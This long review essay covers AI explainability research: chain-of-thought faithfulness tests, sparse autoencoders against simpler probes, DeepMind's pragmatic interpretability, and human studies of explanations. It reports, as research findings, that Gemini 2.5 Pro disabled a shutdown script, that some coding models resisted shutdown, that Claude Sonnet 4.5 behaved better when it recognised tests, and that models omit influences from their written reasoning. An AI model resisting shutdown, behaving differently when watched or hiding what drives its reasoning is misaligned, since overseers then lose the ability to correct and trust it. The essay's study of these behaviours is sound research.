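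Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by adding a hint to the prompt. Suppose a model recommends approving a loan, but recommends refusal when the researcher adds the line "The branch manager thinks we should refuse". If the model's reasoning discusses the applicant's debts and never mentions the manager, it omits something that changed the decision. The score is the share of changed answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of those 40, the score is 25%.

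The test avoids the problem that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, because nobody has to judge whether the reasoning sounds right. The researcher knows that the hint mattered and only has to check whether the text acknowledges it. But it covers only influences that the researcher planted. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) uses the test to measure a narrow form of faithfulness, because the full reasoning process may be too complex to determine.

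In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a method of adding cues to a prompt and checking whether a model's written reasoning mentioned them. They arranged the example questions so that the correct answers followed a pattern, or added a suggested answer from a supposed expert. These cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it.

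*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises both studies and extends the second to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models acknowledged hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, which depended more on model family and training method than on size. When the hint was someone suggesting an answer, the models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that models suppress the information, though final answers may just be shorter. A loan applicant who saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

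The higher figures don't prove that models have become more faithful since 2025, because the score depends heavily on who or what judges whether a text acknowledges the hint. In earlier work, Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that suggest an answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

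### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. Any short text must leave out most of what a network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg made a similar point in 2020. They called for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation is an approximation and somebody will always find a case where it fails.

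To support this, Zaman and Srivastava had small models answer the same question many times. If the hint changed the answer in *n* attempts and the reasoning mentioned it in *c* of them, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen attempts mentions it is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With *n* = 16 and *c* = 2, this is 12.5% for one attempt and 77% for eight. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model came close to 90% with 16 attempts. Extra attempts barely helped when the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata.

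This shows that some models can mention a hint that they usually leave out. It is less reassuring for readers, because the chance that at least one explanation mentions the hint can only rise with more attempts, and an applicant normally gets one explanation. If that explanation omits the factor that decided her case, it hardly matters to her whether researchers call it unfaithful or incomplete.

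Zaman and Srivastava's second argument is stronger. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer often changed, even when the reasoning had never mentioned the hint. Further tests suggested that part of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning. In the loan example, the manager's opinion might lead the model to write a one-sided argument about debts, and that argument might then produce the refusal. The written argument would accurately reflect the last step but omit the manager's influence on it.

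### The newest measurements

In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They asked whether a model's reasoning records a decision to tailor the answer to someone's preferences, since a model can mention a preference once and then follow it without acknowledging that it is doing so. They gave 15 open-weight models questions about topics such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, along with clues to the user's politics or other leanings. Some clues were plain summaries, while others were raw emails or browsing histories. The clues appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool that the model had apparently called.

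All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue was raw material than when it was a summary, and less often when it came from a tool than from the user. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points to 77, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. Gema and colleagues also calculated how often the clue had an unrecorded influence, by multiplying the share of answers that followed the clue by the share of those that didn't record the decision. If half the answers follow the clue and 40% of those record the decision, unrecorded influence affects 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 30% of cases.

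Most earlier tests put the hint in the user's message, where these models' explanations mentioned it most often. A model that processes loans would probably get the branch manager's opinion from an email or a database, so the earlier tests may have overstated how often such a model's explanations would mention it.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested how much single steps of reasoning affect a model's answer. They stopped the model before and after a step, had it finish the problem about 50 times from each point, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model checked for its own mistakes looked equally important, but one had no effect on the chance of reaching that answer, while the other raised it from 52% to 94%.

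Language models trying to pick out the important steps from the text beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. A specially trained model did this fairly well when the final answer was wrong but still did poorly when the answer was right. The experiments used small models and mostly mathematics, so the numbers may not apply to larger models. But the results extend Jacovi and Goldberg's argument from people to machines, since a capable reader, human or machine, can't reliably tell from the text alone which parts mattered.

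### What the reasoning studies cite

Researchers who study written reasoning credit earlier work for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Zaman and Srivastava take their definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg, and Young cites the same article for its warning that faithfulness has several valid definitions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also notes that the question is older than today's language models.

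Neither Young nor Zaman and Srivastava take up the HCI finding that people may trust an explanation with nothing in it, or include such experiments in their reviews of earlier research. Young's warning that monitoring unfaithful reasoning gives "a false sense of security" comes close to this finding, but the study measures what models write, not how people read it.

The older NLP papers had stronger links to HCI. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite a study by Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and others on how people respond to automatically generated reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg cite Abdul and colleagues' survey of HCI research, and mention the finding by Kaur and colleagues that even experts trust explanations too much. But they cite the survey mainly when warning against using HCI measures as evidence of faithfulness. Researchers who followed that advice had a good reason to leave user studies out of their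 experiments, but not to ignore them when concluding whether people can safely rely on what a model writes.

The two kinds of experiment would complement each other. Researchers can replace a model's reasoning with three dots to see whether its answer depends on the text, and they can give people a placebic explanation, one with no real information, to test whether trust depends on what the explanation says.

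## Explanations without a stated use

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if nobody has said what it is for. Critics raised this problem with XAI from its early years. As Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) recall in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Lipton complained in 2016 that interpretability had no agreed meaning, and he distinguished two things people meant by it, transparency (understanding how a model works) and post-hoc explanation. A bank that asks for an "interpretable" loan model might want its officers to be able to follow the arithmetic, or it might just want a sentence for the refusal letter, and a method that provides one may not help with the other.

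In 2017 the machine learning researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim warned that without clear criteria, their colleagues might favour methods that appealed to intuition over methods that worked in practice. They sorted evaluations into three levels, which Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) still use in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*:

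- **Application-grounded:** experts do their real work. Loan officers might decide real applications with and without explanations.
- **Human-grounded:** laypeople do a simplified task, such as guessing which of two invented applicants the model would refuse.
- **Functionally grounded:** no people take part. Researchers measure a property that stands in for usefulness, such as how few reasons an explanation gives.

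The last kind is the cheapest, but it says something about usefulness only if somebody has already shown that the property matters to people.

Krishnan went further in 2020, arguing that people want interpretability in order to achieve other aims, which they can often achieve without it. For example, a bank worried about discrimination could compare decisions on paired applications, as Tripathy and Buckmann did, without knowing how its model works. Their comparison found no bias, even though the model contained a hidden signal about race. Whether a bank would need to know about such a signal depends on what it would do with the knowledge.

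### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Mechanistic researchers reached similar conclusions largely through disappointment with SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on SAEs, judging them mainly by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations with few active features. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported a different kind of test in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*. They wanted a task that mattered to people with no interest in interpretability, so they chose detecting when users ask a chatbot for help with something harmful.

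Users often disguise such requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, for instance by asking it to play a character. The team also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources and with different tricks, so a detector that had only learned to spot particular tricks would fail.

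Smith and colleagues expected probes that use SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts than linear probes on the raw activations. A linear probe can use every number in the activations, including ones that predict the label by accident. A probe limited to a few SAE features, each supposedly a meaningful concept, should be less likely to pick up these accidents.

The result was the opposite. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

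Part of the reason is that the SAE had lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected this and other flaws before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from what the SAE had revealed. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found flaws of this kind with simpler tools. It also tested SAE probes where an advantage seemed most likely, such as when data were scarce or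 labels were wrong, and found that ordinary methods usually did at least as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the researchers' promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline, although they "really wanted SAEs to win". The two sets of results are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda from the DeepMind team also worked with Kantamneni and colleagues.

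AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared ways of steering a model's output towards a chosen concept. To make a model write about overdue payments, a researcher can add the SAE direction for that concept to its activations, ask for the topic in the prompt, or fine-tune the model by training it further on suitable examples. Prompting and fine-tuning often beat the interpretability methods, and even simple baselines beat SAEs. The team that built AxBench, which included Geiger and Potts, was not hostile to interpretability research, and Potts published a defence of it the same year.

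Smith and colleagues could not say why SAEs did badly on harmful intent. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case even a perfect SAE could be the wrong tool, or the SAE may have missed a concept that was there. They also mentioned an Anthropic study in which SAEs had a slight advantage at detecting biology-related misuse. Their own results alone would not have made them change course, but other teams had also reported failures when using SAEs to steer models or make them forget information. The team made SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it, but kept SAEs as one tool among several.

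### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

By the end of 2025 the team had also given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda, who leads it, had lowered his hopes by July, when he told Rob Wiblin in an interview that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a useful contribution alongside other safety methods. In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urged other researchers to change course too, by starting from a goal that would make future AI safer and then picking a "proxy task", something they can measure today that would show progress. It recommends trying the simplest methods first and inventing new ones only when those fail.

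The team had followed this advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning instead of examining its internals, and the model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. Written reasoning can mislead, but the team tested its explanation by changing the instruction. The finding may not apply to every model, since other researchers found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted. The Gemini case still fits Krishnan's argument well, because the team learned what it needed to know without any mechanistic work.

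A second case supports work on internals. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations related to being tested, then subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it, but Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely. SAEs did no better than the simple method. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses this case to argue for the new approach.

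The proxies in Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 scheme replace people, while DeepMind's replace future models. Most of DeepMind's proxy tasks have no end users. For example, researchers score a detector of harmful prompts against labels. The closest task to an application-grounded test is the auditing game, in which researchers try to discover a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model, but the people who use the explanation are still researchers.

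The post thanks nine people by name for making its points earlier. They include Casper, Potts and Been Kim, but not Krishnan or any critic from STS or law. Including Kim gives at least some credit to the 2017 criticism. The team seems to have reached Krishnan's argument independently, although an acknowledgement can't show what they had read.

### Should the field shrink?

In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and L. Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers that mechanistic interpretability deserved much less money and attention. Their essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compares a neural network to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might take up a kilobyte. An explanation about a billion times smaller than the model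 would leave out the unusual cases, where danger often lies.

This is a good argument against a complete explanation in a paragraph, but a much weaker one against a partial explanation, because people usually want to know something specific. The bank may only want to know whether its model uses race, and one sentence could answer that.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that disappointed, including saliency maps, the BERT neurons that changed meaning between datasets, and SAEs. They add a 2023 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, in which researchers spent months finding components involved in one task, but the components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. They conclude from this record that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". The conclusion is too strong, partly because the list includes saliency maps, and Olah chose the name "mechanistic interpretability"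 to distinguish the field from work on them.

The essay recommends representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns spread across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he has a stake in the comparison. Representation engineering also requires access to a model's activations, as do the linear probe that beat SAEs and the steering of Sonnet 4.5. The essay is therefore better read as an argument against starting from a network's smallest parts than against studying internals. DeepMind has accepted much of this argument in its new approach. But one long-standing sceptic, commenting under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, complained that the disappointment had been "entirely foreseeable" and that the community had been too deferential to Olah.

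### Judging research by the decisions it enables

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* asks researchers to judge one another's work differently. Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if it leads people to make decisions they otherwise wouldn't about something other than interpretability. They grade it by how precisely it specifies an action and how well the researchers have tested that action. A paper that says its findings "could inform safety research" would score low on both.

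This definition is hard to meet because it depends on what people would have done without the research. A question-mark feature in DeepMind's SAE led the team to correct its data, but the team thought it might have found the flaw anyway with more time. If so, the SAE saved time but didn't change the decision.

Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare their methods with prompting, fine-tuning and other ordinary tools, not only with other interpretability methods. Researchers should say who can act on a result, such as a developer who removes bad training data, a doctor who checks a diagnosis or an auditor who enforces a rule. If an explanation is meant for people making decisions, researchers should normally test whether those people decide better with it.

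As evidence of the problem, Orgad and colleagues report that at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as insufficiently actionable. The figure is hard to interpret. Researchers who submit to a workshop on this subject have presumably thought about it more than most, so the share could be higher elsewhere. But a single reviewer's objection was enough to count. If every paper had three reviewers and each independently flagged just 8% of papers, the share with at least one flag would be

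1 − 0.92³ ≈ 22%.

Seven of the twelve people who wrote the position paper had also organised the workshop, so they had already decided that actionability mattered. The paper cites stronger evidence from Marius Mosbach, one of the seven, and colleagues. They found in 2024 that language researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for ideas and seldom for changes to how they train, design or evaluate models.

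### Foundations before new methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that, before developing more methods, XAI researchers should say what an explanation is for and how to tell whether it worked. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. In 77% of the papers the main contribution was a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve. Of the 617 papers, 56% tested faithfulness and 11% included user studies.

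The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. That sample is too small to confirm the low percentages. If the model wrongly reported a user study in 6% of the papers without one, more than half of the 11% would be errors. If it missed some user studies, the true figure would be higher. Still, the 11% is consistent with the earlier counts, which also found that only a minority of papers test explanations on people.

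Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only ten because it had rigorous research behind it. Fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and fifteen had trouble explaining the results to end users. Even so, 26 said the methods had helped moderately or significantly. People who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and practitioners can like explanations they misunderstand. Some may also have learned something useful about their data.

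Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt studies of a model's internals that mainly aim to explain deep learning scientifically. This seems reasonable, since physicists can study turbulence without first saying who will use the results, but the exemption is hard to apply. A study of circuits might describe itself as science in its methods section and promise safer AI in its introduction, and their criticism would apply only because of that promise. Mechanistic interpretability accounts for 19% of the papers in their count, and concept-based methods, including SAEs, for 31%, with some overlap. They criticise SAEs for leaving "concept" undefined and for steering models poorly.

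The exemption doesn't cover DeepMind's work, which aims at safety. It also shouldn't excuse anyone from testing their claims, because a scientific account of a circuit can be wrong even if nobody uses it to make a decision.

### Which critics they credit

| Earlier criticism | Orgad and colleagues | Moshkovitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton on the meanings of interpretability | Summarised | Not cited |
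| Doshi-Velez and Kim on evaluation | Summarised | Summarised and built on |
| Miller on how people explain | Summarised | Cited as help with definitions |
| Krishnan on other means to the same aims | Cited once, in a list | Not cited |
| Ehsan and Riedl on human-centred explanation | Not cited | Cited, with other HCI work, as a call to echo |
| Ananny and Crawford on the limits of transparency | Not cited | Not cited |

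Both papers take up and credit the 2017 criticism. Krishnan receives less credit. Orgad and colleagues cite her only for the complaint that interpretability has had little practical effect, although their demand for comparison with prompting and fine-tuning is close to her main argument that an explanation is unnecessary if a simpler tool achieves the aim.

They do credit the word "actionable" to HCI and to research on recourse, which tells people what they could change to get a different decision, such as raising their income to qualify for a loan. They widen the term to cover developers who improve a model. Ehsan and Riedl had proposed actionability as a standard for explanations in 2024 but are not cited, which suggests that the idea reached mechanistic researchers by another route.

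Neither paper deals with the critics who ask whether an explanation gives people any power over an institution. Moshkovitz and colleagues come closest. They cite a well-known law journal article on automated decisions and the GDPR, but as an example of a precisely defined explanation. They also note that explanations without control can frustrate users, and ask researchers to specify who may change what. But their main concern is feedback that improves the system, rather than helping a refused applicant get the bank to reconsider.

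### The case for curiosity

At a mechanistic interpretability workshop in December 2025, David Bau of Northeastern University answered DeepMind's post by comparing the field's situation to a 17th-century transformation in glassmaking on the Venetian island of Murano (*In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau 2025). As Orgad and colleagues summarise his argument, nobody can yet predict which techniques will turn out to be useful, so researchers should remain free to follow their curiosity. A commenter under DeepMind's post similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

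The history of the field gives this argument some support. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory, in which patterns retrieve stored information. They recommended no action, but other researchers later used the idea to develop ways to edit facts in a model. Orgad and colleagues also credit the discovery of induction heads with influencing the design of Mamba, an alternative to the usual language model architecture.

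DeepMind's own best example also supports Bau. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use. Jack Lindsey, who leads the team responsible, finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful along the way. In another project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two exploring what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they arrived at anything testable.

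Google DeepMind's team replies that Lindsey's team has unusual access to new models and unusually good judgement, and that most researchers would do better to explore open-endedly for only about two weeks before deciding whether to continue. It accepts that some researchers should pursue basic science, which may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but believes that too many already do. Nobody has counted them, and examples chosen afterwards can't show whether there are too many, because people remember the curiosity-driven projects that succeeded and forget the others.

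The same problem affects claims of practical success. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 200 papers on finding and changing parts of a language model to make it safer, more capable or more efficient, but the list doesn't show how often simpler methods would have worked as well. In the talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov describes removing sensitive information from a model by altering specific neurons, though he adds that such techniques still need automation to work beyond simple tasks.

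Some cited successes also depended little on interpretability. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a system that cut costs by up to 98% by sending a question to an expensive model only when a cheaper model's answer looked unreliable. They explain in their appendix that the system judged reliability with a separate scoring program, not with interpretability techniques.

Research on the chess program AlphaZero is a better example. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts new to human players from its internals and found that grandmasters could learn them. The researchers could not have prompted AlphaZero for these concepts instead, because it does not use language.

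## Studies of people who use explanations

The chess researchers tested their explanations on the people meant to learn from them. HCI researchers have done the same with more ordinary explanations. People often liked an explanation, and it sometimes helped them predict what the model would do, but it seldom led them to better decisions.

### What people want from an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller 2017, published in a journal in 2019) reviews more than 250 social science publications on explanation. Miller particularly emphasizes contrast, the idea that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. Philosophers call the event that happened the "fact" and the one the person expected the "foil". For example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air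 conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

The same applies to a circuit. Suppose a researcher traces the refused loan to four features that each add to a score, and the model refuses anyone who scores 3 or more. The table compares the applicant with a neighbour whose loan the model approved.

| Feature | Applicant | Neighbour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
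| Late payment | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Large loan for the income | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Rural county | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

A list ranked by contribution would put the mortgage first, but the neighbour has one too. The model refused the applicant and not him because of the late payment, which accounts for 1.1 of the 1.2 points between them. If she had expected the bank to offer her a smaller loan, none of these numbers would explain why it didn't.

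People want only a cause or two, and they find statistics unsatisfying unless a cause explains them. Explaining is also a kind of conversation. The psychologist Denis Hilton argued that it should follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative talk, which are roughly to say only what you have evidence for, say no more than necessary, be relevant and be clear. If the applicant already knows about her late payment, she may need to hear how long it will count against her. Under the rule about evidence, a researcher who labels a feature "late payment" after reading a few passages should check that it doesn't respond just as strongly to passages about late trains.

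Miller concludes that showing people a chain of causes is not enough to explain anything to them, and that most lay users could not interpret the chain anyway. By this standard, a circuit diagram only provides information that someone could use to build an explanation.

Mechanistic researchers could answer that the survey concerns everyday explanations of particular events, while they want general accounts of how models work. The survey offers them some support by citing two philosophers, Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber. They think people who ask out of curiosity may have no foil in mind and want an unbroken causal chain, which is close to what the strictest mechanistic researchers demand of one another. The survey's psychological findings therefore matter most when researchers explain a model to applicants, doctors or regulators.

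Mechanistic researchers already use contrasts in their experiments. In activation patching, a researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and copy one activation into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the activation helps explain why the model had answered Rome and not Paris. Lincroft and colleagues describe the method as an application of causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique, so they and other mechanistic researchers seem to have reached the idea of contrast independently of the psychologists. However, the researcher chooses the foil, here Paris, and a user may have a different one in mind.

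Miller suggests that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes work better than the true one. This conflicts with the demand for faithfulness. He also notes that the explainer and the listener may then have different goals. For example, a bank could use the same psychology to help an applicant understand a refusal or to stop her from questioning it.

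### Simple models and strange apartments

Many researchers assume that people will use a model better if it is simple and they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants had a model that used the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used eight facts about the apartment. Some could see the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The two models made the same rounded predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the models.

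Participants who saw the two-fact model's formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who used the eight-fact model without seeing its formula, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one.

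The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, which used New York prices, the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the model priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to notice the problem, yet they corrected the prediction less than people who could not see it. A rough standardised effect size is 2*t*/√*df*, where *t* is the test statistic and *df* the degrees of freedom:

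- New York prices: 2 × 2.97 / √994 ≈ 0.19
- prices scaled down to typical US levels: 2 × 4.16 / √594 ≈ 0.34

Both effects are fairly small and come from a single unusual apartment, but they are the opposite of what advocates of transparency would expect.

The two later experiments suggest why. In one, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note pointing out the unusual apartments essentially eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues infer that the formula had given people too much to take in, so they overlooked the strange apartment. The participants were laypeople, and an estate agent might have noticed three bathrooms immediately. Still, the result suggests that a bank should have its loan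 officers assess a file themselves before they see the model's output.

### Explanations that win agreement

Many experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, but in one of them people could have improved just by agreeing with the AI system more often. They were asked to spot fake hotel reviews, and were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the system and its explanations. The system was right 87% of the time on its own.

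Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a US law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence level, and some saw both of these plus an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review.

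On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations also produced no significant gain on the other two tasks.

For beer reviews and law school questions, this average hid two opposite effects. An explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Each participant judged 50 beer reviews, and the AI was right about 42 of them. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by 2 percentage points on those 42 and lowers it by 10 points on the other eight. On average, each person gains 42 × 0.02 = 0.84 correct answers and loses 8 × 0.10 = 0.80. A bank with similar results that tracked only overall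 accuracy would see almost no change, even though its loan officers had become worse at catching the model's mistakes.

Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

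Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether explanations helped. On beer reviews, 57% of participants found the AI's assistance useful when they saw only its confidence. With explanations written by a person, 70% found it useful, but they were not significantly more accurate.

The experiment is better evidence about plausible explanations than about faithful ones. One of the researchers chose the phrases for the human explanations of reviews. For the law school questions, the team condensed explanations of the correct answers from a preparation book and made up supporting arguments for the wrong ones. None of these explanations described what the model had computed. The highlights for other participants came from LIME, which only approximates a model's behaviour. A mechanistic researcher might hope that a faithful explanation would look wrong when the model was wrong, and so make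 people more cautious. This is possible, but in the experiment by Nourani and colleagues, explanations that made little sense to people led them to underestimate a system's accuracy. Only a similar experiment with mechanistic explanations could show whether they help people tell good advice from bad.

### What the pooled evidence shows

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of experiments in which people worked with AI. It covered more than 300 effect sizes and found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together, according to *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, a summary by the design agency Big Medium. Explanations don't seem to improve decisions in general, but an average near zero can include some explanations that help and others that harm.

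Later work supports this reading. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025) calls the evidence mixed. It used a game in which people guessed locations, and found that the best kind of explanation depended on a person's openness and experience.

Explanations can also make people reject advice. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule an AI if its explanation highlighted gender instead of information relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their decisions to overrule it were no more accurate than other people's. A loan officer might similarly overrule a model after reading that it contains a feature for race, without knowing whether that feature affected the case she was reviewing.

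### Human studies in mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic researchers have run some studies with people too. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel showed participants images that strongly activated one unit of an image classifier and images that hardly activated it. Participants then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses and concluded that units in larger and newer models were no easier to understand than those in GoogLeNet, a classifier from 2014.

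This large, careful study tested whether people can predict a unit's activity from examples, much like the automated scores for SAE features but with human judges. It did not test whether this knowledge helps anyone make a decision. The apartment experiments suggest that it might not, since the participants who were best at predicting the model did not use it any better than the others.

Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens, a browser tool that lets beginners inspect and change a language model's activations. Before building it, they held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students used the logit lens, which translates the activations at each layer into the words they come closest to, as if the model had to answer at that point. One student wrote a list of gendered pairs and left the last one, which began with "pilot", for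 the model to complete. The model's final answer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot", but "steward" had ranked highly at several earlier layers. That might be a hidden stereotype, but the student did not know how to draw a firm conclusion about the model from it.

When the researchers asked the students what they thought of interpretability techniques, several said they had no opinion or that they trusted the logit lens because of their dealings with the workshop's facilitators, not because of anything in its output. Trusting an expert is often sensible, but the students would probably have trusted the technique just as much if the facilitators had misunderstood it. The workshop was small and used an early version of the teaching material, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

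Lincroft and colleagues then compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to how language models are built, in an experiment with 61 laypeople. PatchLens users answered 7.4 of 13 test questions correctly on average, and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers for PatchLens users to 0.3 more, so the comparison is inconclusive. PatchLens users reported less mental effort, and 21 of 32 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users.

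PatchLens users also tended to overrate what they had learned. Their ratings of their own understanding exceeded their test accuracy on six of nine topics, while Transformer Explainer users' ratings did so on only one. These counts depend on an arbitrary choice to treat a rating of 3 out of 5 as equal to 50% accuracy. But PatchLens users rated themselves slightly higher on average despite scoring lower, so the two groups can't have judged themselves equally well.

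Like most user studies of explanations, this one focused on a particular audience, as Orgad and colleagues recommend. They write that a radiologist, for example, needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, and that a developer needs something more specific than "layers 7 and 9 interact together".

Mechanistic researchers have used and cited some of the user research. Lincroft and colleagues cite earlier evidence that both practitioners and end users read too much into explanations, and they state each technique's limits next to its results. Sharkey and colleagues cited no such evidence when they recommended a dashboard for chatbot users.

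### Are experts any better?

In Kaur, Nori and colleagues' *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), the participants who misread the interpretability tools were practitioners. Their mistakes weaken the reply that misreadings by laypeople or philosophy students hardly matter because mechanistic tools are for experts.

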